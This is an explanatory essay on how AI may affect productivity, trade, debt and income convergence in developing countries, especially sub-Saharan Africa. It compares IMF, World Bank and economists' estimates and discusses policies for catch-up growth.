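*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI will raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by between 0.2 and 2.1 per cent over a decade. The low figure is for current conditions, and an IMF article published by IPS (2026) calls it "little more than a rounding error". The high figure depends on faster adoption, use in more industries, and better power, internet access and skills. At best, GDP would be about 4 per cent higher after ten years.

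### Why the estimates are so far apart

The main disagreement is about how much AI will raise growth in rich countries. A 5.4 per cent gain over ten years adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, while full automation in Latham-Proença's scenario adds 16 points. If the gain is half a point, a ten-year delay costs poor countries only about 5 per cent of their income under his formula.

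The modest estimates also differ widely. Cerutti and colleagues contrast two studies of rich economies. Daron Acemoglu estimates that firms will profitably hand over 4.6 per cent of tasks to AI within ten years, raising productivity in those tasks by 27 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the figures at 30 per cent of tasks and savings of 40 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives 1.2 and 12 per cent, before allowing for labour's share of costs. The 40 per cent figure is based on experiments published in 2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

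None of these calculations includes robots that build more robots, which is the source of very fast growth in Latham-Proença's model. The IMF's figures are more useful if AI mainly helps with office work, and Latham-Proença's are more useful if it also takes over work on farms, in factories and on building sites.

The World Bank's figures are closer to the IMF's. In its 2026 report, the Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). If those jobs paid average wages and their productivity rose by 20 per cent, overall productivity would rise by about 3 per cent.

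That is hard to reconcile with the World Bank's claim, reported in B&FT's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in amid weak growth* (2026), that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Income that grows by 2 per cent a year rises sevenfold in a century. The same rise in a decade would take growth of about 22 per cent a year, faster than in Latham-Proença's fully automated economy. The claim is more plausible for particular services, such as medical screening, than for income.

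### Convergence or divergence?

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* bases its case that poor countries can catch up largely on cheap tools adapted to local needs. The UN Development Programme is more pessimistic. It warns that AI could bring a new era of rising inequality between countries, after fifty years in which the gap narrowed.

Björkegren's view lies between these. He expects AI that assists skilled workers to favour rich countries, but thinks AI that does whole jobs could help poor ones more. He adds that even automated systems will probably need oversight from people with deep expertise. Such experts may be available in Brazil or India but not in poorer countries.

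Wages give mixed evidence on how much poor countries would gain from cheap expertise. Björkegren notes that a college education raises pay slightly more in lower-income countries, which suggests that skilled work is valuable there. But some graduates work on rich countries' problems, for example in call centres, and many could earn more by moving abroad. Their pay may therefore overstate how much skilled work the local economy can use.

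The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz are more concerned about trade. They argue in INET's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* that labour-saving AI could undo the gains that developing countries have made from globalisation. Many of these countries grew by exporting goods made with cheap labour, which is less of an advantage if machines can do the work. The profits would also go mainly to the companies that own the technology, most of which are in rich countries.

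Trade could still bring wages in rich and poor countries closer together. If AI does skilled office work but not physical work, it competes with the kind of workers who are more common in rich countries, and makes physical work relatively scarce. Suppose average wages are 100 in a rich country and 20 in a poor one, and AI changes them to 80 and 30. The ratio falls from 5 to 2.7. But if AI profits add 90 per person in the rich country and 2 in the poor one, total incomes are 170 and 32, and the ratio rises to 5.3. Whether incomes converge depends on who owns the AI as well as which jobs it does.

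### Gains and losses that don't depend on local adoption

A country can benefit from AI without using it by buying what others make with it. In *Six takes on AI and global development* (2026), the development economist Karthik Tadepalli expects most of AI's long-run value to come from such products, including medicines, energy sources and seeds. Agricultural research now concentrates on American crops and growing conditions. If AI made it much cheaper to breed and test new varieties, research on African crops could become worthwhile for the first time.

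Cheaper imports could matter more than local AI use. In the IMF's model, low-income countries' imports equal about 33 per cent of their GDP. If import prices fell by 20 per cent relative to export prices, these countries would save 6.6 per cent of GDP on the same imports. That is three times the IMF's highest estimate of the productivity gain from AI in sub-Saharan Africa. But if export prices fell just as much as import prices, the benefit would disappear.

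Imported products also depend on other services and on funding. A new malaria drug requires a clinic to prescribe it and somebody to pay for it, and a better seed requires a dealer within reach of the farm. Latham-Proença argues similarly that people who remain poor will be able to buy few of the new goods, even at low prices.

Poor countries can also lose from AI without adopting it. Tadepalli thinks AI has ended the prospect of growing by exporting call-centre and back-office work, a strategy that helped India and, to a lesser extent, the Philippines. He adds that few other countries could have copied them anyway. Good local infrastructure offers little protection against this loss, because the customers who stop buying are abroad.

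Exporters of goods could suffer as well. Latham-Proença doubts that Ethiopia's clothing industry could compete with highly automated factories, though he expects more demand for minerals and tourism. Cerutti and colleagues find that AI could also weaken rich countries' currencies by making their services cheaper. Poor countries would then pay less for imports from rich countries, but their exporters would face more competition.

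AI investment could also raise interest rates worldwide, and Tadepalli warns that this might push heavily indebted countries into default. A government that owes 60 per cent of GDP and eventually refinances it all at a rate two percentage points higher would pay an extra 1.2 per cent of GDP in interest every year. Some of that would go to lenders at home, but for many countries the cost could easily exceed the IMF's low estimate of what AI would add.

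### What could shorten the delay

In a follow-up, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Latham-Proença advises poor countries to acquire as many productive AI-enhanced machines as they can. He describes a near-worst-case scenario in which automation abroad makes exporting harder, so poor countries earn fewer dollars to buy machines. Investors also move their money to rich countries, which raises borrowing costs for poor ones. The first wave of AI mainly does office work, so it does little for a country such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people farm and roads, trucks and houses are scarce.

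This is much more pessimistic than his August model, in which even the delayed countries grow by nearly 7 per cent a year. That model leaves out trade and capital flows and assumes that delayed countries eventually get the machines. In the follow-up, low investment can keep a country poor, which leaves it with too little money to invest the next year.

His remedy is to find out what stops firms from investing in better technology and remove those obstacles. Tadepalli, summarising the proposal, identifies finance as the most important obstacle. Governments could borrow abroad or raise money at home, as some in East Asia did by holding down the interest paid to savers so that businesses could borrow cheaply. Tadepalli sees an advantage in this approach over growth based on education, since a country can import machines much faster than it can train a workforce.

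Borrowing abroad would be risky because the scenario that makes machines valuable also makes loans expensive. Grigorian also warns that indebted governments can't afford costly AI industrial policies. Funding cheap credit from domestic savings avoids foreign debt, but it takes income from ordinary households, and the loans could go to well-connected firms.

Latham-Proença is less hopeful about a national fund that buys shares in leading AI companies. Such a fund could earn dividends even when a bad power supply or a missing spare part would leave machines such as self-driving tractors idle. However, shares do not by themselves produce food or build houses.

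More machines might not make most people better off, either. Workers earned much of the new income when countries grew by making clothes, but the machines' owners would earn most of it if machines did the work. Tadepalli thinks poor countries would then need far more redistribution, and he worries that some governments would have little reason to provide it once they no longer depended on people's labour.

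If machines become the main source of growth, infrastructure will matter more than it does for chatbots, because a warehouse full of robots needs steady power on site. Schindler and colleagues recommend starting power and internet projects early because they take so long.
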